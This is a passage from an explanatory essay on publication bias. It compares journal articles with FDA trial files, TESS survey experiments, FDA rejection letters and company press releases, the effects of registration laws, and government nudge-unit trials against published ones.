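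Journal reports agreed with the FDA on every trial of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two newest drugs. Across all four drugs, the effect size was 0.29 in the articles and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a difference of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but this is weak evidence that selective publication had ended. The FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so this calculation leaves out many of the disappointing results that companies would have had reason to hide.

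Turner and colleagues think new rules probably played a large part in the improvement. Leading journals had begun to require trial registration, and a 2007 US law required companies to report many trial results publicly. They acknowledge that much the same might have happened without the rules, because lawsuits and research, including their own earlier study, had drawn so much attention to antidepressants. The newer trials were also about three times as large. A company tends to treat all its trials of a drug in the same way, so the follow-up in some respects compares four publishing decisions rather than 30 independent ones. Researchers who applied the method to drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety had also found selective reporting, but less of it than among the older antidepressants.

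### Survey experiments

Few research funders in the social sciences can supply a complete file of their studies, but Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) can. This American programme runs survey experiments for academics on nationally representative samples. Researchers submit proposals, other academics review them, and in recent years TESS has accepted fewer than a quarter. It archives every experiment it runs, so outsiders know which experiments exist, whether or not they are published.

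In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed up the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers reporting the experiments, then e-mailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They classed results as strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They could use 221 of the 249 experiments.

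| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Strong results were roughly three times as likely as null results to be published in a journal (about 62% versus 21%). Experiments with null results made up 22% of all the experiments but 9% of the published ones.

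These counts also show where the selection occurred, which the FDA's file could not do. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Of the results they did write up, journals published 59% of the null ones and 64% of the strong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still published 59% of those, about 27 of the 48 null results would have appeared instead of 10.

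Journals may still be partly responsible for the missing null results, because researchers may have expected rejection. Franco and colleagues received detailed e-mails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed that such results could not be published, even when they found them interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. The few null results that researchers did write up may also have been the most interesting, in which case journals might have been less likely to accept the rest.

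Some of the doubts about the antidepressant trials don't apply to the TESS experiments. Reviewers had approved every design, one survey firm ran nearly all the experiments, and TESS required samples large enough to detect a plausible effect. Poor quality is therefore a less likely reason for a result to go unpublished. The most recent experiments are more likely to have been unpublished because of delay, since the researchers worked from the archive as it stood in January 2014.

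The TESS file is also weaker because no independent body checked the results against the planned analyses, as the FDA did for drug trials. The original proposals were not public, so Franco and colleagues could not tell which analyses the researchers had planned, and they relied on the researchers' own descriptions of their results. A researcher who tried several analyses and reported the one that supported the hypothesis would count as having a strong result. The study therefore measures whether results were published, but provides little evidence of whether the published results were accurate.

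### Studies that never enter the file

A file is complete only for the studies it is meant to cover. In 2008, Turner and colleagues wrote that companies had to register with the FDA the trials they intended to use to support an application. In 2022, they described the requirement as covering all phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the middle and late stages of testing in patients. If a company withheld a trial from both the FDA and the journals, the comparison would not detect it. The file also excludes trials that companies run after approval and trials by independent academics.

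The antidepressant studies measured benefits but not harms, which companies may have different reasons to play down. Turner and colleagues mention finding, in separate work on the older drugs, that articles often reported serious side effects incompletely.

TESS experiments are carefully reviewed and use expensive samples, so they may not resemble the rest of social science. Franco and colleagues argue that selective publication is probably at least as strong elsewhere, because researchers who have competed for a grant and waited for their data have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

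Limits on access leave further gaps in the file. According to *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, a guide for reviewers of drug evidence, the FDA's website generally has no reviews of drugs approved before 1997, and newer reviews have sometimes been posted late. More seriously, Herder (2018) pointed out in *Reviving the FDA's Authority* that the agency had become more open only about approved drugs, while its reasons for refusing others stayed confidential. All 16 antidepressants in Turner's two studies had won approval. Rejected drugs probably had more non-positive trials and companies with less reason to publish them, so the records of approved drugs alone may understate how much is missing from the published literature.

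### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA will not approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Until 2025, the public usually learned about a rejection only from the company, if at all. FDA staff could see both accounts, and in 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases.

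The researchers divided each letter into separate statements about what was wrong with the application, then checked whether the press release contained each one. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the releases matched 93 of 687 statements, or 14%. The share was similar for statements about efficacy (30 of 191) and safety (22 of 150). Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and for another 21% the release matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). Seven letters cited high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned them, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge*.

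The figure of 14% makes the companies look worse than they were, because a press release is short and a letter can list many minor defects. Lurie and colleagues did not expect a release to cover everything. The omission of deaths is much harder to excuse. Turner's study could compare favourable with unfavourable results, but every letter here was bad news, so Lurie and colleagues could not test whether companies passed on favourable statements more readily than unfavourable ones.

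Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), also working at the FDA, examined 103 such refusals in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Companies announced 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the agency had given, about 5%. Most of the reasons were scientific, so companies were not just leaving out paperwork errors.

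### The release of the letters since 2025

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. That September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. For the first time, outsiders could repeat Lurie's comparison, including for drugs that never reached the market.

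The FDA has not applied this policy consistently. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, the agency stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice, and released 14 more in July. On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported signs of another pause, but the agency published a prominent letter five days later. Lawyers have questioned whether the releases are legal, because the FDA's regulations presume that the existence of an application is confidential. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* describes a proposed rule that would remove this presumption, though one lawyer doubted that it would settle every dispute about the letters' contents.

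The letter that appeared in November concerned ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. Its developer, Summit Therapeutics, had announced the rejection two days earlier, explaining that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, which the company's trial had not shown. Summit also called the drug's safety profile acceptable and manageable. BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* compares the announcement with the letter. The FDA also could not establish that the delay in disease progression applied to American patients, because 257 of the 275 cases of progression or death (93%) occurred in patients who had enrolled in China. The agency had warned Summit about this in 2023 and 2025. It also considered the delay modest in light of the added risk of serious side effects. By Lurie's method, the announcement would match the letter on survival but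 not on these other concerns.

Analysts believe that companies have become more forthcoming now that anyone can check their statements. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, from 2026, the analyst Ritu Baral had this impression but said she had not seen a formal count. Researchers could do such a count by applying Lurie's method to press releases from before and after July 2025. The earlier releases are the better guide to what companies do when nobody can check, because companies wrote them expecting the letters to stay secret.

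A published letter gives only the FDA's side of a dispute. After the FDA released its first letter rejecting a muscular dystrophy treatment from Capricor Therapeutics, the company accused the agency of misinterpreting its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Hobbs (2026) reports in *Watchdog Wednesday* that the FDA rejected the treatment again in November and published that letter too. The letters often contain redactions, and the agency does not publish the minutes of its meetings with companies. Outsiders can therefore establish that a company left out one of the FDA's objections, but often cannot judge whether the objection was right.

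## Comparing results before and after disclosure became compulsory

Reporting was more accurate for the newer antidepressants in the FDA's file than for the older ones, but researchers cannot tell from the file whether new disclosure rules were the reason. Some have approached that question by comparing selection among trials from before and after the date of a rule, then asking whether the rule explains the difference.

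### What the comparison assumes

A before-and-after study assumes that selection would have stayed the same without the rule. This assumption can fail if, for example, journals became more willing to print null results, a scandal embarrassed companies, or the later trials tested different drugs. A slow trend is especially easy to mistake for the effect of a rule. Suppose the share of non-positive trials that journals publish rises by three percentage points every year, and a law takes effect halfway through a 14-year period. The average for the last seven years will be 21 points higher than the average for the first seven, even if the law did nothing. A researcher with enough trials to plot each year separately could see that the share kept rising at the same rate after the law took effect.

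A stronger design, difference-in-differences, adds a group that the rule doesn't cover. Imagine that journals publish 40% of non-positive trials in both groups before a law, and afterwards publish 90% in the covered group and 60% in the exempt group. The estimated effect of the law is

(90 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 30 percentage points

A before-and-after study of the covered trials alone would have attributed all 50 points to the law. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in which results journals preferred to publish.

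The design assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate then depends on how the researcher measures change. If the exempt group had risen from 60% to 80%, that would be a rise of 20 points or of one third. Adding 20 points to the covered group's 40% gives an expected level of 60% without the law, while raising it by one third gives about 53%, so the estimated effect is either 30 or about 37 points. The estimate will be too small if the law also raises the exempt group's rate, for instance because a company adopts one publication policy for all its trials.

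American law exempts trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy, so these trials could serve as a comparison group. However, the FDA keeps no file on them, so a researcher would need a complete list from another source, such as a funder or an ethics committee. None of the three studies described below has an exempt group.

### How the American rules developed

Congress ordered a public trial registry in 1997, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. The law required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and few sponsors registered other trials. The medical editors' 2005 policy, which made registration a condition of publication in their journals, had a wider reach. In *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, Gresham, Meinert and colleagues (2022) count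 1,873 registered trials that started in 2000, 7,728 in 2005 and 13,402 in 2010. The early figures overstate registration at the time, because sponsors registered some of those trials years after they began.

The FDA Amendments Act of September 2007 legally required registration for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase. It also required sponsors to post results on the registry, which the editors had not asked for. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what sponsors must post: how many participants entered and left, their characteristics, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the harms. Sponsors enter this information in tables, which leave less room for spin than an article does.

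The duty to report results took effect in stages. At first, a company testing a new drug could wait to report until 30 days after the FDA approved it, and did not have to report at all if approval never came. Regulations that took effect in January 2017 closed most of this gap. Sponsors must now generally report within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, and National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this applies whether or not the product is approved. Trials that ended before the regulations took effect remain exempt if the FDA has never approved the product, according to a letter from the FDA (2024). The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, which runs the compliance tracker *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* from Oxford, considers the law to have come into force in practice only for trials due to report after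 January 2018.

Dividing trials at 2007 therefore compares a period when registration was partly voluntary with one when registration was compulsory and compulsory reporting was incomplete. The editors' policy came only two years earlier, so it had already affected most of the trials that the law affected.

### Psychiatric and neurological drugs

Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, used the FDA's complete file to compare trials covered by the 2007 law with earlier ones. They took 142 efficacy trials from the FDA's reviews of 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. The law covered 41 of these trials, which either began after Congress passed it or were still running in December 2007. The other 101 were too early to be covered. As in the antidepressant studies,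 the researchers judged each article against the FDA's verdict on the trial.

| Period and FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Misleading article | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law, positive | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Before the law, non-positive | 29 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| After the law, positive | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| After the law, non-positive | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

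One of the misleading articles reported significant improvements in pain with milnacipran, a drug for fibromyalgia. When the FDA's reviewers examined pain separately, they found no significant effect.

To summarize the change, Zou and colleagues divided the relative risk of publication before the law by the relative risk after it. If a and b are again the publication probabilities of positive and non-positive trials,

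ratio of relative risks = (a before / b before) / (a after / b after)

Before the law, journals published all 72 positive trials and 19 of the 29 non-positive ones, so the relative risk was 1 / 0.655, or about 1.5. After the law they published everything, so it was 1 / 1. The ratio of the two is also about 1.5. When Zou and colleagues counted only articles that agreed with the FDA, the relative risk fell from about 2.4 to 1.2, and the ratio was about 2. (Their text prints 2.47 for the earlier relative risk and 2.06 for the ratio, but their counts give 2.42 and 2.01.)

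The later relative risk of exactly 1 is less certain than it looks. Journals published all 41 trials, so both probabilities equal 1, and so does the relative risk. The paper gives it a confidence interval from 1 to 1, which has no width because the outcomes did not vary. The interval for the ratio, 1.16 to 1.99, is almost the same as the interval for the earlier period alone, as if the later relative risk were known perfectly.

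This result is based on six non-positive trials. If journals had kept publishing such trials at the old rate of 19 in 29, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six appearing. A conventional test comparing 19 in 29 with 6 in 6 gives a p-value of about 0.15. Zou and colleagues report a significant improvement (p = 0.04) for the trials that the FDA judged plainly negative, where publication rose from 5 of 13 to 5 of 5, but this comparison leaves out the equivocal trials.

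The formula can be rearranged to show what the ratio controls for:

ratio of relative risks = (b after / b before) / (a after / a before)

This ratio is a difference-in-differences on a multiplicative scale, with positive trials as the comparison group. It cannot account for a general rise in publication here, because journals were already publishing every positive trial before the law and that group's rate could not increase. Otherwise, a change that made every kind of trial easier to publish, such as the opening of new journals, would have raised both halves of the fraction and left the ratio at 1. The ratio also cannot account for changes that favoured non-positive trials in particular, such as campaigns for transparency. Zou and colleagues mention these campaigns and the editors' policy as other possible causes, and say that their design can establish only an association.

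The evidence of selection among the earlier trials is more convincing because companies had many more years to publish them than the later trials before the researchers finished searching for articles in March 2017. Delay should therefore have made the later trials look worse. Some articles were so hard to find, though, that Zou and colleagues doubt practising doctors would have come across them.

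### When there are fewer bad results to hide

The share of positive trials in Zou's data also rose, from 71% (72 of 101) before the law to 85% (35 of 41) after it. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017), a companion study by several of the same researchers, found a similar shift in 183 trials of 30 new drugs for cardiovascular disease and diabetes, also approved between 2005 and 2014. The FDA judged 76% of the earlier trials positive and 91% of the later ones.

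| Period and FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article more positive than the FDA | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law, positive | 80 | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| Before the law, non-positive | 25 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| After the law, positive | 71 | 69 | 0 | 2 |
| After the law, non-positive | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Based on journal articles alone, the success rate for the earlier trials was 98% (91 of 93), 22 percentage points above the FDA's figure. For the later trials, it was 93% (71 of 76), only two points above the FDA's. The drop from 22 points to two does not isolate the law's effect, because the gap depends on how many non-positive trials companies have as well as how they treat them.

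We can estimate both parts from the table. The later trials included 71 positive ones and only seven others. If companies had treated them as they treated the earlier trials, leaving 32% of the non-positive ones unpublished and presenting another 60% as better than they were, the journals would have shown about 99% success against the FDA's 91%. The gap would have shrunk to eight points with no improvement in reporting. If instead the FDA had judged only 76% of the later trials positive, but companies had reported them as they actually did, the gap would have shrunk to about six points. Either change alone could explain most of the improvement, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of what the law achieved.

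Publication probabilities are a better measure because they compare trials with the same verdict. Before the law, 95% of positive trials and 68% of non-positive ones had articles, compared with 97% and 100% afterwards. The improvement is much larger when only articles that agreed with the FDA are counted. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as non-positive ones to have such an article before the law, and 1.4 times as likely afterwards. These figures also depend on only seven later trials.

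The two studies together give firmer evidence. Companies had left 18 of the 54 earlier non-positive trials without an article, but none of the 13 later ones. If the 18 trials without articles had been distributed at random among all 67, they would all have fallen in the earlier period only about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the trials as independent, but in Phillips's study just three drugs accounted for most of the trials that had no article or had one more favourable than the FDA's review. A trial of one of these, the diabetes drug pramlintide, had failed on its planned measure, blood sugar control at 52 weeks, and the article emphasized an improvement at 13 weeks. If the FDA had reviewed those three drugs a few years later, the comparison might have looked quite different.

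The earlier difference in publication also came entirely from diabetes trials. Journals had published all 38 positive diabetes trials but only 8 of the 15 others, while they had published about 90% of both kinds of heart drug trials. Diabetes trials made up half of the earlier sample and 73% of the later one. If companies had behaved as before, this increase would have widened the difference, so it cannot explain why the difference disappeared.

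It also does not explain why the FDA judged more of the later trials positive, since a smaller share of diabetes trials than of heart trials had been positive before the law (72% against 81%). Trial size may be part of the reason, because the proportion of trials with at least 500 patients rose from 44% to 60%, and larger trials are more likely to detect a real effect. The sampling may also have contributed. To count as a later trial, a study had to finish after December 2007 and support an approval by the end of 2014. Trials of drugs that failed repeatedly and took longer to reach the market are less likely to meet both conditions. The law may also have led companies to abandon trials they expected to fail, which would be a real effect of the law but not an effect on reporting.

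Phillips and colleagues also suspect that reporting improved more gradually than a comparison of two periods suggests, as researchers and editors got used to the new requirements, but there were too few non-positive trials to track the change year by year. Together, the two studies make it likely that companies reported bad results better after 2007, but they don't show how much of the improvement was due to the law.

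### Large heart trials and the choice of outcome

Both of these studies relied on the FDA's judgment of which trials had really succeeded. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, had no such judgment to rely on and compared the published results directly. They collected large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease that were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH, and cost more than $500,000 a year.

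| Result for the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0005). Investigators had registered all 25 later trials before publishing them, but none of the 30 earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration may have caused much of the fall, because it requires investigators to name their primary outcome publicly before they publish.

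Withheld trials probably do not explain the earlier period's high success rate, because researchers published nearly all trials of this size. In an earlier NHLBI analysis, the figure was 97%, and Kaplan and Irvin found main results for 74 of the 84 trials they sought. Even if all ten missing trials were early ones that showed no benefit, the earlier success rate would fall only to 43% (17 of 40). If so few trials were missing and the treatments were no better than later ones, the extra successes must have arisen within the published trials. Earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and present the most favourable as the main result. The articles for 7 of the 30 earlier trials did not name a primary outcome, while every later article named one.

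Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to substitute those measures for the primary outcome, 12 to 14 trials would have counted as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is 48% to 56%, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

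This is evidence that earlier investigators had the opportunity to report selectively, not that they did so. Some of the 12 benefits may also be false positives, which are common in trials that measure many outcomes. A direct test would compare the protocols of the earlier trials with their articles, as Chan and colleagues did for the Danish trials.

Deaths provide a partial check, since investigators have little discretion in counting them. If the later treatments had been worse, they should also have done less to reduce deaths. Five earlier trials reported a significant reduction in deaths and at most one later trial did, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials, they found no significant effect on deaths in either period. This only weakly supports the idea that outcome choice mattered, because many of the earlier trials were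 too small to detect a change in deaths or did not report them.

The biggest difficulty is that no trials were registered before 2000 and all were registered afterwards. Anything else that changed around 2000 would therefore explain the data equally well, and no statistical adjustment can separate its effect from that of registration. To do that, a researcher would need some early trials with registered outcomes or some late ones without.

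The start dates further weaken the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so their investigators must have registered them partway through or near the end. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes between registering and publishing, but it could not have constrained how they designed the trials.

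Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Testing new drugs against effective older ones would make success harder, but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Industry influence should have pushed results towards success, yet companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. They thought a shortage of good new drugs was unlikely because most of the trials tested treatments that had already passed earlier studies.

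They found two explanations harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment could add less benefit. The NHLBI had also become more involved in running trials. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute took a direct part in almost 80% of the later ones. Its staff may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain, or held investigators to their protocols whether or not a registry existed.

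The earlier and later trials also measured different kinds of outcomes. By a rough sorting of the main outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones used measurements such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which usually respond to treatment sooner than deaths and heart attacks do. This difference doesn't explain the whole decline, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

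The share of positive results fell sharply after registration in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, but rose after the law in Phillips and colleagues' data. Neither change measures selection by itself. Phillips and colleagues could use the FDA's verdicts to separate a change in results from a change in reporting, while Kaplan and Irvin could not. Kaplan and Irvin's study gives good reason to suspect outcome choice in the earlier heart trials, but little evidence of how much of it registration prevented.

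### How many sponsors comply

When sponsors only partly comply with a disclosure rule, a before-and-after study may measure a much smaller effect than full disclosure would have. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the first trials due to report under the new regulations. Sponsors had posted results for about 41% of them within the one-year deadline and about 64% by the time of the study.

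Reporting has since improved, but compliance is still far from complete. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely subject to the law had no results on the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the announcement does not break down the missing trials by outcome. Some sponsors may have been hiding failures, while others, including publicly funded academics, may have neglected the paperwork.

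Trials that support new drugs have a much better record. All 41 of the later trials in Zou's study had results on the registry, though only 32 met the deadline. In Phillips's study, 90% of the later trials had results there. Companies also seem to report well on studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. Research that RAPS described in July 2026 found that they had published the vast majority of results from the completed studies. A company that needs the FDA's goodwill has more reason to comply than one whose drug has failed, or than a university doctor running a single trial. The improvement that Zou and Phillips found may therefore not extend to trials missing from the FDA's approval files.

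Enforcement has been light. The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day if they fail to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. In 2023 the advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA refused to commit to a number. It said that software cannot reliably determine which trials the law covers, so its staff must check confidential documents by hand. It also said that more than 430 inspections had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with the later figure of 29.6%, unless the sponsors it inspects are unusually diligent.

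By December 2023 the FDA had issued five formal notices and sought no fines. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no fines in July 2026. Two more notices went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex that October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA says its preliminary warnings work well and that most sponsors fix the problem without further action.

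The effect of weak compliance on an estimate depends on who fails to comply. In the 200-study field from the first section, journals published 95 of the 100 positive studies and 40 of the 100 others, a relative risk of about 2.4. Suppose a law requires publication, and three in five of the sponsors who would not have published obey it, regardless of their results. The record will then contain 98 positive studies and 76 others, and the relative risk will fall to about 1.3. A researcher who assumed that everyone had complied would divide the old figure by the new one and conclude that positive studies had been only 1.8 times as likely as the others to be published before the law.

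The error is worse if sponsors obey the law only when the result is positive. The five missing positive studies then appear but the 60 missing non-positive ones don't, which raises the relative risk to 2.5. The law would seem to have increased selective publication, although it has made five more results public and suppressed none.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by grouping trials by whether the law covered them, as Zou and Phillips did using dates, rather than by whether the sponsor complied. Comparing trials that have posted results with trials that haven't would bring back the selection that the law was meant to remove. A complete file also helps, because it includes trials whose sponsors ignored the law, along with their results.

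The registry alone offers no such protection. Suppose 29.6% of the trials due to report had no posted results, and half of the trials with posted results were positive. The true share of positive trials could then be as low as 35%, if every missing trial was negative, or as high as 65%, if every missing trial was positive.

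## Comparing studies published by choice with studies reported regardless of result

A before-and-after study cannot easily separate the effect of a disclosure rule from the effects of other changes in the same years. Researchers can avoid this problem when they can compare two groups of similar studies from the same period, one published by choice and the other reported regardless of result. However, the groups contain different studies, which may differ in more than how they were disclosed.

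Write P for the average effect in the published studies, T for the average effect in all studies of that kind, published or not, and R for the average in the fully reported studies. The gap between the two groups is then

P − R = (P − T) + (T − R)

The first part is the exaggeration caused by selective reporting, and the second is a real difference between the two kinds of study. Researchers can observe P and R but have to estimate T.

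### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and financial incentives much the same. Hundreds of academic papers have tested nudges, and governments have set up "nudge units" to use them. Two American units, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which works mostly with cities, kept a record of every trial they ran from 2015 to July 2019.

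In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared these trials with trials in academic journals. Of the units' 165 trials, they kept the 126 that randomly assigned people to a nudge or a clear control group, offered no money, and measured a yes-or-no outcome such as whether someone paid a fine. They then applied the same criteria to 102 published studies from two earlier reviews, which left 26. They also dropped the few nudges in both groups that changed what happens when a person does nothing, because these can have unusually large effects.

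| | Journal trials | Nudge unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | about 23.6 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median smallest effect a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Nudges delivered in person | 28% | 1% |
| Nudges that simplified or added information | 5% | 59% |
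| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

In the nudge units' trials, about 17% of people in the control groups did what the government wanted, and nudges raised this by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The effect in the journal trials was six times as large.

Selective publication does not affect the nudge units' average, because it includes all 126 eligible trials, only 16 of which academics had written up. The journal trials show signs of selection. DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper looks at the most significant nudge in each trial, reasoning that a paper needs only one success to be publishable. In nine journal trials, that nudge's t-statistic was between 1.96, the significance threshold, and 2.96. In only two was it between 0.96 and 1.96. The nudge units' trials showed no such jump at the threshold.

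### How small samples make selection worse

Publishing mainly significant results exaggerates even real effects, as the first section showed, especially when samples are small. Suppose a nudge truly raises an outcome by 1.4 points. A trial that can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, like the typical journal trial, has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its estimate must exceed 4.4 points to be significant. The chance of that is about 9%, and the significant estimates will average about 5.5 points, nearly four times the true effect.

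The typical nudge unit trial has a standard error of about 0.3 points. At that precision, a nudge with a true effect of about 1.4 points would almost always reach significance, and the average of the significant trials would still be about 1.4. Rejecting every null result would therefore bias a literature of large trials very little, so DellaVigna and Linos treat selection and low power together instead of attributing a separate share of the gap to each.

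### How DellaVigna and Linos divide the gap

*RCTs to Scale* estimates T by fitting a selection model to the journal trials. The model estimates how effective such nudges are and how much less likely a trial is to be published if none of its nudges has a statistically significant effect. A version in the supplement also includes characteristics of the nudges, such as whether someone delivered them in person, and can predict what the journal trials would have found if their nudges had the nudge units' typical mix of characteristics.

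| Step | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Journal trials as published | 8.7 |
| After correcting for selective publication | 3.1 |
| After also adjusting to the nudge units' typical characteristics | 1.6 |
| Nudge unit trials, in the same model | 1.6 |

The first step removes 5.6 points (77%) of the 7.3-point gap between the published averages, and the second removes another 1.5 points (20%). Other versions of the model divide the gap somewhat differently. The article's summary attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low power, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

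DellaVigna and Linos also checked whether academics design better nudges. The federal unit's trials that involved a university researcher had an average effect of 1.0 points, the same as the unit's trials overall. The city unit, which usually designed its trials without academics, averaged 1.7 points. Academic involvement therefore does not explain the gap, although the units' staff reported that official constraints had pushed their nudges further from the design they wanted.

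### The least secure step

The correction from 8.7 to about 3 points is the least certain part of the division because it depends on unpublished trials that outsiders can't see. Only three of the 26 journal trials had no nudge with a significant effect, and the papers on two of those emphasized a significant result for a subgroup or another outcome. The model uses these three trials to estimate how many similar ones went unpublished. Its standard error for the corrected average is 1.4 points, so T could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5.8. If we treat the two published averages as exact, selection could account for anywhere from 40% of the gap to more than all of it.

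The answer also depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. If they follow a single bell curve, the corrected average is 5.2 points and selection explains only about half of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos reject that assumption with good reason, because most published effects lie between 0 and 10 points but a few are far larger, and a single bell curve fits that pattern badly. Their model uses a mixture of two or three bell curves instead, which lowers the average to about 3 points.

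Selection and real differences are also hard to tell apart in these data. Researchers usually test in-person nudges on small samples, and these nudges may also work better, so the larger effects in small trials could be partly real even though they look like selection. In the working paper, adjusting for each trial's statistical power closed the whole gap, while adjusting for the characteristics of the nudges, with no allowance for selection, closed about two thirds of it. The two explanations overlap, and the data cannot show how much of the overlap is due to each. The working paper concluded that selection could account for the full difference, and the published article lowered this to about 70%.

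The 16 nudge unit trials that academics wrote up offer a rough test of the selection model, because results are available for all 126 trials. The average effect was 1.0 points in the 16 trials and 1.4 in the full set. When DellaVigna and Linos applied the model to the 16 trials alone, it gave a corrected average of about 0.4, which is further from the full-set average than the uncorrected figure.

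The model also estimated that a trial with no significant nudge was only 0.07 times as likely to be written up as a trial with one. Of the 16 trials that academics wrote up, 11 had a significant nudge and five did not. If half of all 126 trials had a significant nudge, academics wrote up 11 of the 63 with one and 5 of the 63 without, so trials without one were about 0.45 times as likely to be written up. Sixteen trials are too few to prove much, and academics may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to their results, but both comparisons suggest that the model can overcorrect.

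Even a correct estimate of selection would not show that the published effects were wrong. Journals that favour large effects will publish both lucky results, which would shrink if someone repeated the trial, and nudges that really do work unusually well. DellaVigna and Linos say they cannot measure how much each contributes, because the government trials did not repeat the published ones. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines other reasons why nudges disappoint at scale, including substitution effects, in which a nudge towards one action displaces another, and people's motivation before they receive the nudge.

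A reader of the journals would have expected too much of a government nudge. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, including academics, students and government staff, to predict the results. Their median guess for the nudge units was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who worked in nudge units guessed 1.95. They had seen ordinary trials, including those that no journal published. But their median guess for the journal trials was only 3.3 points, far below the actual 8.7. Each group seems to have generalized from the results it usually saw.

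### Registered Reports

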